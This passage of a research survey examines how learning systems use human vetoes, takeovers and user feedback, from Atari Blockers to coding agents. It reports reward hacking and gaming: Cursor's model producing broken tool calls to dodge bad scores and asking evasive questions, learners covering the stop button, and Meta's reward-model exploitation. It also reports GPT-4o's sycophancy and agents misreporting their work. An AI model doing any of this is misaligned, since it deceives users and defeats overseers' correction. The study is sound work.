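Here t is the time a person needs for each observation, ρ is the number of observations per attempted catastrophe, and N is the number of attempted catastrophes needed to train the Blocker. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which gives about four and a half hours. Once the learner had mostly stopped attempting catastrophes, ρ rose to about 100,000. At that rate, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. Penalising vetoed actions can make it harder to train a Blocker because the learner soon stops providing examples. For Montezuma's Revenge, where a player can fall off ledges in many different rooms, the researchers estimated that a person would have to watch for at least a year.

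The researchers had also chosen catastrophes that a person could prevent at the last moment, in games they could slow down. A car already going too fast for the next bend is a much harder case. But the Pong Blocker worked equally well for other learners, including one that had previously been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. An automated veto can therefore protect against a learner that has picked up the wrong behaviour from its reward, provided the Blocker recognises every form of the catastrophe.

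### What a takeover tells the learner

In Pong, the safe substitute was always to move up. When a person takes the controls of a robot, they usually do something more specific, so a single takeover is a veto, a correction and a demonstration. The timing of the takeover suggests that the robot was doing something wrong, and the person's movements suggest what would have been better. The periods when the person doesn't intervene are also informative. Researchers disagree about which of these signals the learner should use.

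In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) base the learner's reward only on when a person takes over. The learner receives −1 for the step just before a takeover and 0 for every other step. The method doesn't assume that the person's own actions were good, because Luo and colleagues argue that noticing a mistake is easier than correcting it well. For example, a safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision has identified a real problem, but the car should learn to avoid the situation rather than to brake at the last moment.

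In one simulation, a two-legged walker learned from a teacher with about 20 per cent of an expert's skill. RLIF scored 103, where 100 is expert level, while a method that imitated the teacher's actions scored 12. RLIF scored only 19 when the takeovers came at random moments, so its success depended on their timing. But the simulated teacher timed its takeovers using a separate estimate of how good each action was, and this estimate could be much better than the teacher's own walking. The timing therefore gave the learner indirect information about the true reward that a real beginner might not be able to provide.

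Other methods treat the takeover as an example for the robot to learn from. HIL-SERL, a system for training robot arms, stores the person's movements alongside earlier demonstrations and trains on both. The reward still depends on whether the robot completes the task, such as getting a plug into a socket, and a takeover carries no penalty. The person's movements can therefore help the robot reach its first successes, and the robot can later use the task reward to learn better movements.

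Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, combine the two readings. During a takeover, their system PVP4Real sets a target value of 1 for the person's action and −1 for the action the robot would have taken. It also trains the robot to imitate the person. Unlike RLIF, it doesn't automatically penalize the step before the takeover. That step gets a discounted share of the value of the best action available next, which may be the person's.

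Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, model how people decide to take over, so that the learner can also use the moments when they don't. A person is more likely to step in if their own action would be much better than what they expect the robot to do:

P(takeover) = Φ(Q(person's action) − Q(expected robot action) − c)

Φ is the normal distribution's cumulative probability, which is 0.5 at zero and about 0.84 at 1. The constant c is the effort of taking over. Suppose the person's action is worth 5 and c is 1. If they expect the robot's action to be worth 3, the probability of a takeover is 84 per cent. If they expect it to be worth 4.5, the probability falls to 31 per cent. If c is 3, the probability is only 16 per cent even when they expect the robot's action to be worth 3. Leaving the robot alone is therefore stronger evidence of approval when taking over is easy. This model is similar to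 Loftin's model of silence, but it includes effort and what the person expects.

### Results with robots and drivers

Real people have trained robots with all of these methods, often in well under an hour. With RLIF, a robot arm learned from camera images to fit a peg into a tight hole. After 20 minutes of training, including pauses and resets, it succeeded every time. It also learned to unfold a cloth, with 95 per cent success.

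Peng and colleagues trained a delivery robot to drive along a corridor with about seven minutes of human supervision. It then avoided a walking person in 90 per cent of tests and stopped in every test where someone suddenly appeared. A robot that only imitated demonstrations, with the same amount of human data, succeeded in 45 per cent of the first tests and 60 per cent of the second. The comparison doesn't show that marking rejected actions caused the improvement, because takeovers also produce examples from situations where the robot gets into trouble, and good demonstrations contain few of these.

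In the MILE experiment, a robot arm had to put an eight-sided block through a matching hole. Its initial policy, trained on 120 demonstrations, couldn't do the task. After four rounds of three attempts each, with a person taking over when necessary, it succeeded 80 per cent of the time, while imitation-based methods barely improved. In a separate study with ten people, MILE also predicted takeovers better than an ordinary neural network. But Korkmaz and Bıyık compared MILE with RLIF only in simulation, where the simulated teachers took over according to MILE's own model. This gave MILE an advantage, much as the timing of the simulated takeovers helped RLIF in its own tests.

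*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared several systems on five tasks with the same robot arm, including plugging in a USB connector and folding a towel. HIL-SERL averaged 84 per cent success, but a person controlled the arm for 54 per cent of the training steps. The new system, UniIntervene++, averaged 90 per cent success, with a person in control for less than 1 per cent of the steps. Two programs did most of the correcting instead, one by steering the arm back towards a successful demonstration and the other by following a plan for the task.

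This reduced the time people spent at the controls, but not necessarily the total human effort. A program or a person still assisted for 56 per cent of the steps, and someone had to prepare the planning program for each kind of task. Success fell to zero on both tasks where the researchers removed that program. The count also leaves out time spent watching, and the system still relied on a person to step in if the robot became unsafe.

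| System | How it uses a takeover | Success after training | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLIF | Penalty for the step before | 100% peg, 95% cloth | 20 minutes of training for the peg |
| HIL-SERL | Example, with no penalty | 84% over five tasks | In control for 54% of steps |
| UniIntervene++ | Example, with no penalty | 90% over the same five tasks | In control for 0.8% of steps |
| PVP4Real | Example, plus a mark against the robot's choice | 85–100% in the corridor | About 7 minutes |
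| MILE | Example, plus evidence from when people step in | 80% with the block | 12 attempts, after 120 demonstrations |

The table shows that robots can learn well from takeovers with or without a penalty. HIL-SERL and UniIntervene++ didn't need a penalty because they had a separate reward for completing the task. Only these two were tested on the same tasks, so we can't use the table to rank the methods.

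*Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy* (Xue, An and Yan) comes closest to using separate channels for the different messages in a takeover. In AGSA, the paper's system, a program decides when to ask the person to take over. The person says whether the request was justified, drives for a few steps, and then says whether this takeover went better than the previous one. These answers train the program that makes the requests. The learner receives −1 for the step before each takeover, but never imitates the person's driving.

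Students who were new to the task tested AGSA in a driving simulator, with random delays added to the controls. Cars trained with AGSA completed 40 per cent of test drives, compared with 19 per cent for RLIF and 17 per cent for PVP, a forerunner of PVP4Real. With AGSA, the students had to pay attention for only 40 per cent of the training steps, rather than all of them, and they reported less stress. The AGSA cars had more collisions and other safety violations per test drive than the RLIF cars (5.8 against 3.9), perhaps only because they drove further.

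Much of this improvement may come from the program that makes the requests. In simulations with artificial teachers, removing either type of feedback lowered the average score on all three tasks, although sometimes only slightly. AGSA also takes away the most important feature of a veto, because the person steps in only when the program asks and can't stop the car for a danger that only they have noticed.

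### Should a veto affect the reward?

The main argument for learning from vetoes is that otherwise people have to keep repeating them. The Q-learner in the carpet example is safely interruptible, but its owner has to stop it at the edge of the carpet every time. That is acceptable if an automatic Blocker does it, but it is exhausting for a person, and nothing protects the carpet when the owner is out. RLIF's results show that vetoes are also informative.

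People sometimes stop a learner for reasons unrelated to its choice, such as rain or a cat in the way, so a stop is not always evidence of a bad choice. A commercial agent that asks permission before acting faces the same ambiguity when a user refuses. Occasional unrelated stops would probably do less harm than the random takeovers in the RLIF simulations, but they might not be occasional for a household robot that meets the same cat every day.

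A penalty can also teach the learner to avoid the person instead of the mistake. Suppose the mopping robot's owner still stops half of its attempts to cross the carpet, and the log now records a reward of −5 for the proposed crossing each time. The average value of crossing falls to 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−5) = 2.5, so walking up to the carpet is worth about 2.3. The tiles are worth 5, but covering the button is still worth 6. Even a robot trained with Q-learning would now cover the button, because the penalty has made the stop part of the reward.

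RLIF gives a perfect score to a learner that is never interrupted, however it avoids interruption. A peg-inserting arm can do little to avoid interruption except get better at inserting pegs, so the risk is small. The risk is larger for a system that can hide what it is doing or change its own permissions. So far the evidence for this comes from proofs and very small simulated tasks, not from robots trained with takeovers.

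Giving the veto and the evaluation separate channels could avoid much of this problem. Pressing the stop button would give no score, and the owner could separately say whether the robot's choice was wrong. If the owner gives every attempt to cross the carpet −8, whether or not they stop it, covering the button is worth only −3 + 0.9 × (10 − 8) = −1.2, and the robot takes the tiles. If the owner stops the robot because of a cat, they give no score and the robot's plans don't change. This works only if the owner still sees and scores the crossings that the button fails to prevent. A robot that could escape the owner's notice would have the same incentive as before.

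A veto can also affect how much freedom the learner gets without changing its reward. In UniIntervene++, a separate scheduling program determines who controls the robot arm, and only the scheduler is penalized for using assistance. It regularly makes the robot work unaided for a short period. A takeover can end this period early, and the robot gets longer periods only after passing several in a row. The policy that performs the task still learns from the person's movements, but a takeover doesn't reduce its reward.

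None of these experiments compares the same vetoes with and without a penalty. Saunders and colleagues always combined blocking with a penalty, so their results show that adding blocking to penalties helps, but not whether the penalties themselves helped. The results from HIL-SERL and UniIntervene++ suggest that the penalty is unnecessary for a robot with a reliable measure of success. Where takeovers are the only source of reward, as in RLIF, removing the penalty would leave the learner with nothing to learn from, so the person would have to evaluate its behavior in some other way.

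## Records and interviews from systems in use

Commercial AI products already offer many of the channels that researchers build for experiments. A chat system usually has a text box, thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and a stop button. A coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer, may also ask for approval before it acts. Records from these products show what people send when no experimenter has asked them to teach the system. They rarely show what people meant, and the companies that hold most of the records choose which measures to publish. Interviews can supply some of the reasons behind what people sent.

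### Why people give chat systems so little feedback

In *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) start from an earlier count in which fewer than 4 per cent of about a million ChatGPT conversations contained any feedback. Much of that feedback was vague, such as "The flow is not natural". To find out why, they interviewed 16 people for half an hour each. Eleven worked at technology companies or universities and used chat systems for demanding tasks such as coding and research. The other five, who included school teachers and high school graduates, mostly asked for facts and everyday advice.

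The researchers describe four barriers. In each, a failure by the system leads the user to give worse feedback or none.

| Barrier | What the system does | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| Common ground | Loses track of the goal | Restarts the chat or finishes the job alone |
| Verifiability | Makes up facts or sources | Skips the checking |
| Communication | Apologises and repeats itself without asking what the user means | Can't put the problem into words |
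| Informativeness | Does too little, or more than the user asked for | Writes "try again" |

New controls could help with the last two barriers, but a correction button can't help someone who has already closed the chat. Inexperienced users often gave up because they didn't know they could give feedback. One experienced user held back because they were still learning from the answers. A log would show only that these people gave no feedback.

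Sharma and colleagues then built FeedbackGPT, a chat system with extra tools for feedback. Users could highlight a passage as good or in need of work and attach a comment. They could also undo a step, compare two answers, request an explanation, reuse saved instructions or have the system assess their feedback before they sent it. A side panel showed questions generated by the model to help users make vague complaints specific. Twenty people each wrote one text with FeedbackGPT and another with ordinary ChatGPT, in random order.

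| Feedback messages | ChatGPT | FeedbackGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Referred to the goal | 32% | 58% |
| Said what to change | 66% | 91% |
| Were clearly worded | 78% | 85% |
| Average length | 242 characters | 585 characters |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one in clarity. Few studies of modern chat systems randomise the feedback controls, so this is useful evidence although the study was small. But some of the improvement follows from the design. A comment attached to a passage already specifies what it is about, and the system added the highlighted passages to the user's message, which may account for some of the extra length.

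People did not rate their finished texts or their productivity noticeably higher with FeedbackGPT, and nine of the 20 felt they still carried the burden of giving the right feedback. The participants were volunteers from technology companies and universities, who may have had more patience for this work than most users. The model also learned nothing lasting from their messages. The experiment therefore shows that extra channels can produce more specific feedback, but does not show that they help a model learn better.

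### What a complaint adds

Even rare and clumsy feedback is valuable if it gives a model information it couldn't have worked out alone. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested this by asking models to improve faulty answers with and without feedback. They took a strong model's answers to 500 difficult requests, mostly about code, maths and logic, and had a second model plant errors in them. For example, a command to delete inactive accounts might become a command to delete every account. The second model also wrote feedback at three levels of detail.

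| Feedback | Errors fixed by the larger model | Errors fixed by the smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Something is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The three levels correspond roughly to evaluative feedback, critique and correction. All three arrived as text through the same channel, so they differ in the information they contain, not in having separate controls. Telling a model only "that's wrong" still helped compared with asking it to improve its answer without giving feedback.

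The researchers repeated the test with 1,000 complaints from real conversations. The larger model resolved 89 per cent of them when it was shown the complaint and 70 per cent when it was not. For the smaller model, the figures were 53 and 26 per cent. These results are weaker evidence, because a judge model counted a problem as resolved if the new answer addressed the complaint, which gives an advantage to a model that has read it. Human checks also agreed with the judge much less than they did for planted errors, scoring 0.24 compared with 0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

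Before this test, Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed about half of the real complaints because they expressed personal preferences. If one person asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan, training on that request shouldn't make the model give everyone vegan pasta recipes. A developer training one model for everyone has to separate such requests from factual corrections, and a thumbs-down doesn't distinguish them.

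The study also found a weakness in using a judge model to measure the value of feedback. In cases where the larger model had fixed the problem only when it had feedback, the researchers asked the judge to choose between its answers with and without feedback. The judge picked the answer with the fix in only 55 per cent of cases with planted errors and 34 per cent of cases with real complaints. It seemed to favour improvements in style over corrections of substance. A company that relies on such a judge could wrongly conclude that its users' feedback is useless.

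### Purchases and replies in a shopping assistant

*Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes LOFA, a system that learns from the logs of an assistant on the Chinese shopping site JD.com. LOFA uses the conversations and the measured shopping outcomes separately.

In the first stage, purchases provide the reward. The assistant ranks products, and if the one the shopper eventually bought is in place k among the first ten, the reward is

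R = 1 / log₂(k + 1)

An answer scores 1 if it lists the product first, 0.63 if second, 0.5 if third and 0 if the product is missing. An answer in the wrong format scores −1.

The second stage uses shoppers' next replies. A language model sorts them into five types, and LOFA discards the last type because it conveys little about the recommendations.

| Type of reply | What the shopper does | Share of replies used |
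|---|---|---|
| Explicit criticism | Points out that a product breaks a stated requirement | 8% |
| Implicit deduction | Adds a requirement the assistant could have inferred | 66% |
| Pure negative feedback | Rejects the products without a reason | 24% |
| Comparative preference | Reveals a preference by comparing products | 2% |
| Topic shift or abandonment | Changes the subject or gives up | Discarded |

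LOFA then applies self-distillation, as Hübotter and colleagues did with error messages, using each reply and a generated explanation of it as the feedback.

| Training | Purchased product ranked first | Purchased product in top ten | Shopper's concern resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 61.0% | 54.7% |
| Purchases | 41.1% | 85.7% | 56.8% |
| Replies | 27.8% | 59.6% | 60.1% |
| Purchases, then replies | 42.1% | 89.1% | 60.2% |

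Purchases mainly improved the ranking, and replies mainly improved how well the assistant handled shoppers' concerns. This is good evidence that the two signals carry different information. It does not show whether keeping them separate works better than combining them, because no version of the system used a single combined score.

Zhang and colleagues ran these tests on logged sessions, with no live shoppers, and used the same language model to sort the replies and to judge whether the new answers resolved them. In one example, a shopper asked for outfits that could arrive the same day. The assistant offered some that would arrive the next day, and the shopper left without replying, which LOFA treated as a complete rejection. The trained model then promised same-day delivery, and the judge counted the problem as solved, even though the model's first two suggestions came from the same brands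 as outfits the original answer had listed for next-day delivery. A live shopper could have checked whether the promise was true.

### The signals Meta kept

Meta had far more user data and used very little of it as a direct signal. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The researchers trained programs to predict five reactions to a message from the model.

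| Reaction | Meta's decision |
|---|---|
| Continues the conversation within ten minutes | Kept |
| Thumbs-up | Kept |
| "Love" emoji | Dropped |
| Thumbs-down | Dropped |
| Written feedback | Dropped |

Meta kept the two predictors that performed most consistently, but used them only to help select training examples because, as Nie and colleagues explain, user signals stay noisy even after extensive filtering. Meta gave its trained, paid annotators several channels for feedback. Their comparisons of pairs of replies provided the main reward. They also answered set questions, such as whether the model had refused a reasonable request, marked replies that broke the character's description, and rewrote poor ones.

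The decision removed the only clearly negative reaction and the only one expressed in words. The remaining signals are easy to collect but ambiguous. Someone may continue a conversation because they are enjoying it or because the character has misunderstood them.

Meta aimed to increase engagement, meaning how many people used the characters (breadth) and how much they used them (depth). In week-long tests that randomly assigned users to the old or new model, seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8 per cent in breadth and 19.4 per cent in depth. The tests compared whole models, so they don't show what the two user signals contributed. Higher engagement also doesn't establish fidelity to intent, since people can spend longer with a product than they want to.

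The annotators' choices also had limits. Meta's reward model scored version 12's replies higher than its predecessor's in 71 per cent of conversations from users but only 44 per cent of internal ones. Depth of use then fell by 2.9 per cent in the live test, and the model was using far more emojis. Training had exploited errors in the reward model. Meta now treats it as a warning if the reward model favours a new version in more than 65 per cent of conversations.

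### Thumbs-up data in GPT-4o

OpenAI gave user reactions a more direct role in an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which it finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The resulting version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse. OpenAI calls this an early assessment, and its account includes no comparison with a model trained without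 the ratings, so how much they contributed is unknown.

Overloading does not fully explain this case, because someone who enjoys a flattering answer and presses thumbs-up is using an evaluation button to evaluate. But the rating records how the answer felt at the time, while OpenAI wanted answers that served people well. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A separate correction channel would not have helped much, since a flattered user sees nothing to correct. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, considered it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

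The checks before release had a related weakness. OpenAI tried the model on a small group of users and looked at their ratings, their preferences between answers and how much they used it. A model trained to earn a thumbs-up is likely to do well on a test based on user approval and use. Some expert testers who evaluated the model said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they had no veto, and OpenAI released it because the user results were positive. OpenAI has since committed to blocking a release over such concerns even when the user tests look good.

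### Coding agents rewarded for user reactions

Cursor, which makes a code editor, also trains models on its users' behaviour. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes how the company used accepted and rejected suggestions to train a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a similar approach for Composer, the company's coding agent. Cursor turns users' responses to the current version of Composer into rewards and can release a new version every five hours.

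In a live comparison, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.3 per cent more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.1 per cent. But training also exploited two gaps in the reward:

- Cursor had been discarding any attempt that contained an invalid command to a tool, such as a program for reading files. A broken command therefore protected the model from a bad score, and the model learned to produce one on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor now counts these attempts as failures.
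- Part of the reward depended on the edits the model made, so a clarifying question carried no risk. The model began asking questions in place of making risky edits, and its rate of editing fell until Cursor changed the reward.

Both problems resemble the covered stop button in the theory of vetoes, because the model avoided the evaluation without improving its work. The second is harder to fix because users sometimes want a question, and a reward based only on edits is the same for a useful question as for an evasive one.

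Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real users are trying to get things done. These two problems fit that argument because they stopped the agent from doing its job, but GPT-4o fits it less well, since users in early tests liked the fault.

### Interruptions and corrections

Logs from coding agents are the most detailed record of how people supervise AI systems in use. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, developers interrupted the agent in 4.5 per cent of turns. In 45.7 per cent, they corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure after it had finished. The agent stopped to ask a question in only about 3 per cent of turns.

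Developers objected in words about ten times as often as they pressed stop. Yet a language model rated 87.5 per cent of the sessions at least 50 out of 100 for success. Objections seem to be a normal part of getting work done, and a learner that treated each one as a negative judgement of the whole session would often be wrong. These developers were early adopters who chose to share their work, and language models also sorted the messages, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere.

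*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines what developers objected to in 20,574 sessions. Some of these sessions come from an earlier release of the SWE-chat data, so the study is not independent of the SWE-chat study. A language model identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer pushed back, and human reviewers judged 93 per cent of a sample to be genuine. The agent had broken an explicit instruction in 38 per cent of episodes, misread the request in 27 per cent, and misreported its own work in 23 per cent, though an episode could belong to more than one group.

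In the largest group, developers had already given advice in words and the agent hadn't followed it. This fits poorly with the view that people mainly need more ways to express themselves. More channels seem more useful for misread requests. In 44 per cent of those cases, the request left out something important, and an agent that asked about it could have prevented some of the errors.

Tang and colleagues also report that 91 per cent of the resolutions visible in the chat logs required an explicit correction from the user. But only 9 per cent of episodes, about 1,500, had a visible resolution. In the rest, the developer may have fixed the code by hand, accepted the fault or given up, and the logs don't record which.

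Interruptions are also ambiguous. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude sorted the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. The most common were to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent) and to stop an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 per cent). Other people had received enough help (7 per cent), wanted to do the next step themselves (7 per cent) or had changed their requirements (5 per cent). These last three reasons, almost a fifth of interruptions, didn't imply that the agent had done anything wrong, but a method such as RLIF would have penalised the agent for all of them. Claude inferred the reasons from the logs, without anyone asking the users.

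Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, but Baumann's team found the reverse in SWE-chat. The two datasets cover different users and periods, and the researchers may have counted questions differently.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed people who use coding agents. Respondents said they stepped in mainly when an agent departed from the intent, scope or direction of the task, and they wanted it to check in at similar points. Of those who had stepped in because of a misunderstanding, 66 per cent wanted the agent to pause when instructions were ambiguous, a higher share than among other respondents.

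### When approval becomes routine

Many coding agents ask permission before they run a command, which lets the user veto each one. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of these requests. A high rate is unsurprising because most commands are harmless, but Anthropic suspects that many people approve without reading.

To test this, the company had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks in a practice environment. At one point in each session, a permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier, which works much like the Blocker in the Atari experiments, stopped 89 per cent of the same commands.

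The decline suggests that frequent requests make people less attentive. The overall rate may be too pessimistic, because the testers had no files of their own to lose. Anthropic also ran the study while deciding whether to make the classifier the default, and published it to explain that decision. As the software developer Simon Willison points out, the classifier still missed 11 per cent of the commands.

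Routine approval is also poor evidence for a learning system. Suppose people approve 97 per cent of safe commands and 86.4 per cent of dangerous ones, as these two sets of figures suggest. An approval then barely changes the odds that a command is dangerous, multiplying them by 0.864 / 0.97, or about 0.89, while a rejection multiplies them by 0.136 / 0.03, or about 4.5. A system that counted every approval as praise would mostly learn from people's habit of approving commands.

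People pay more attention to some requests than to others. When Claude presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39 per cent of the time. The comparison with single commands doesn't prove that people read plans more carefully, because plans contain more to disagree with. But it suggests that a veto is more informative when the agent asks for approval less often and about larger decisions.

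Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of sessions with the classifier. These figures rely on a model's grading of the harm. Users had also chosen their own settings, so differences between the users or their tasks could explain part of the gap.

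Many users had already given up some of their vetoes. About 62 per cent had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. In Anthropic's earlier study, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns against 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have switched from approving every step to watching and interrupting, although people who stay for 750 sessions may have worked differently from the start.
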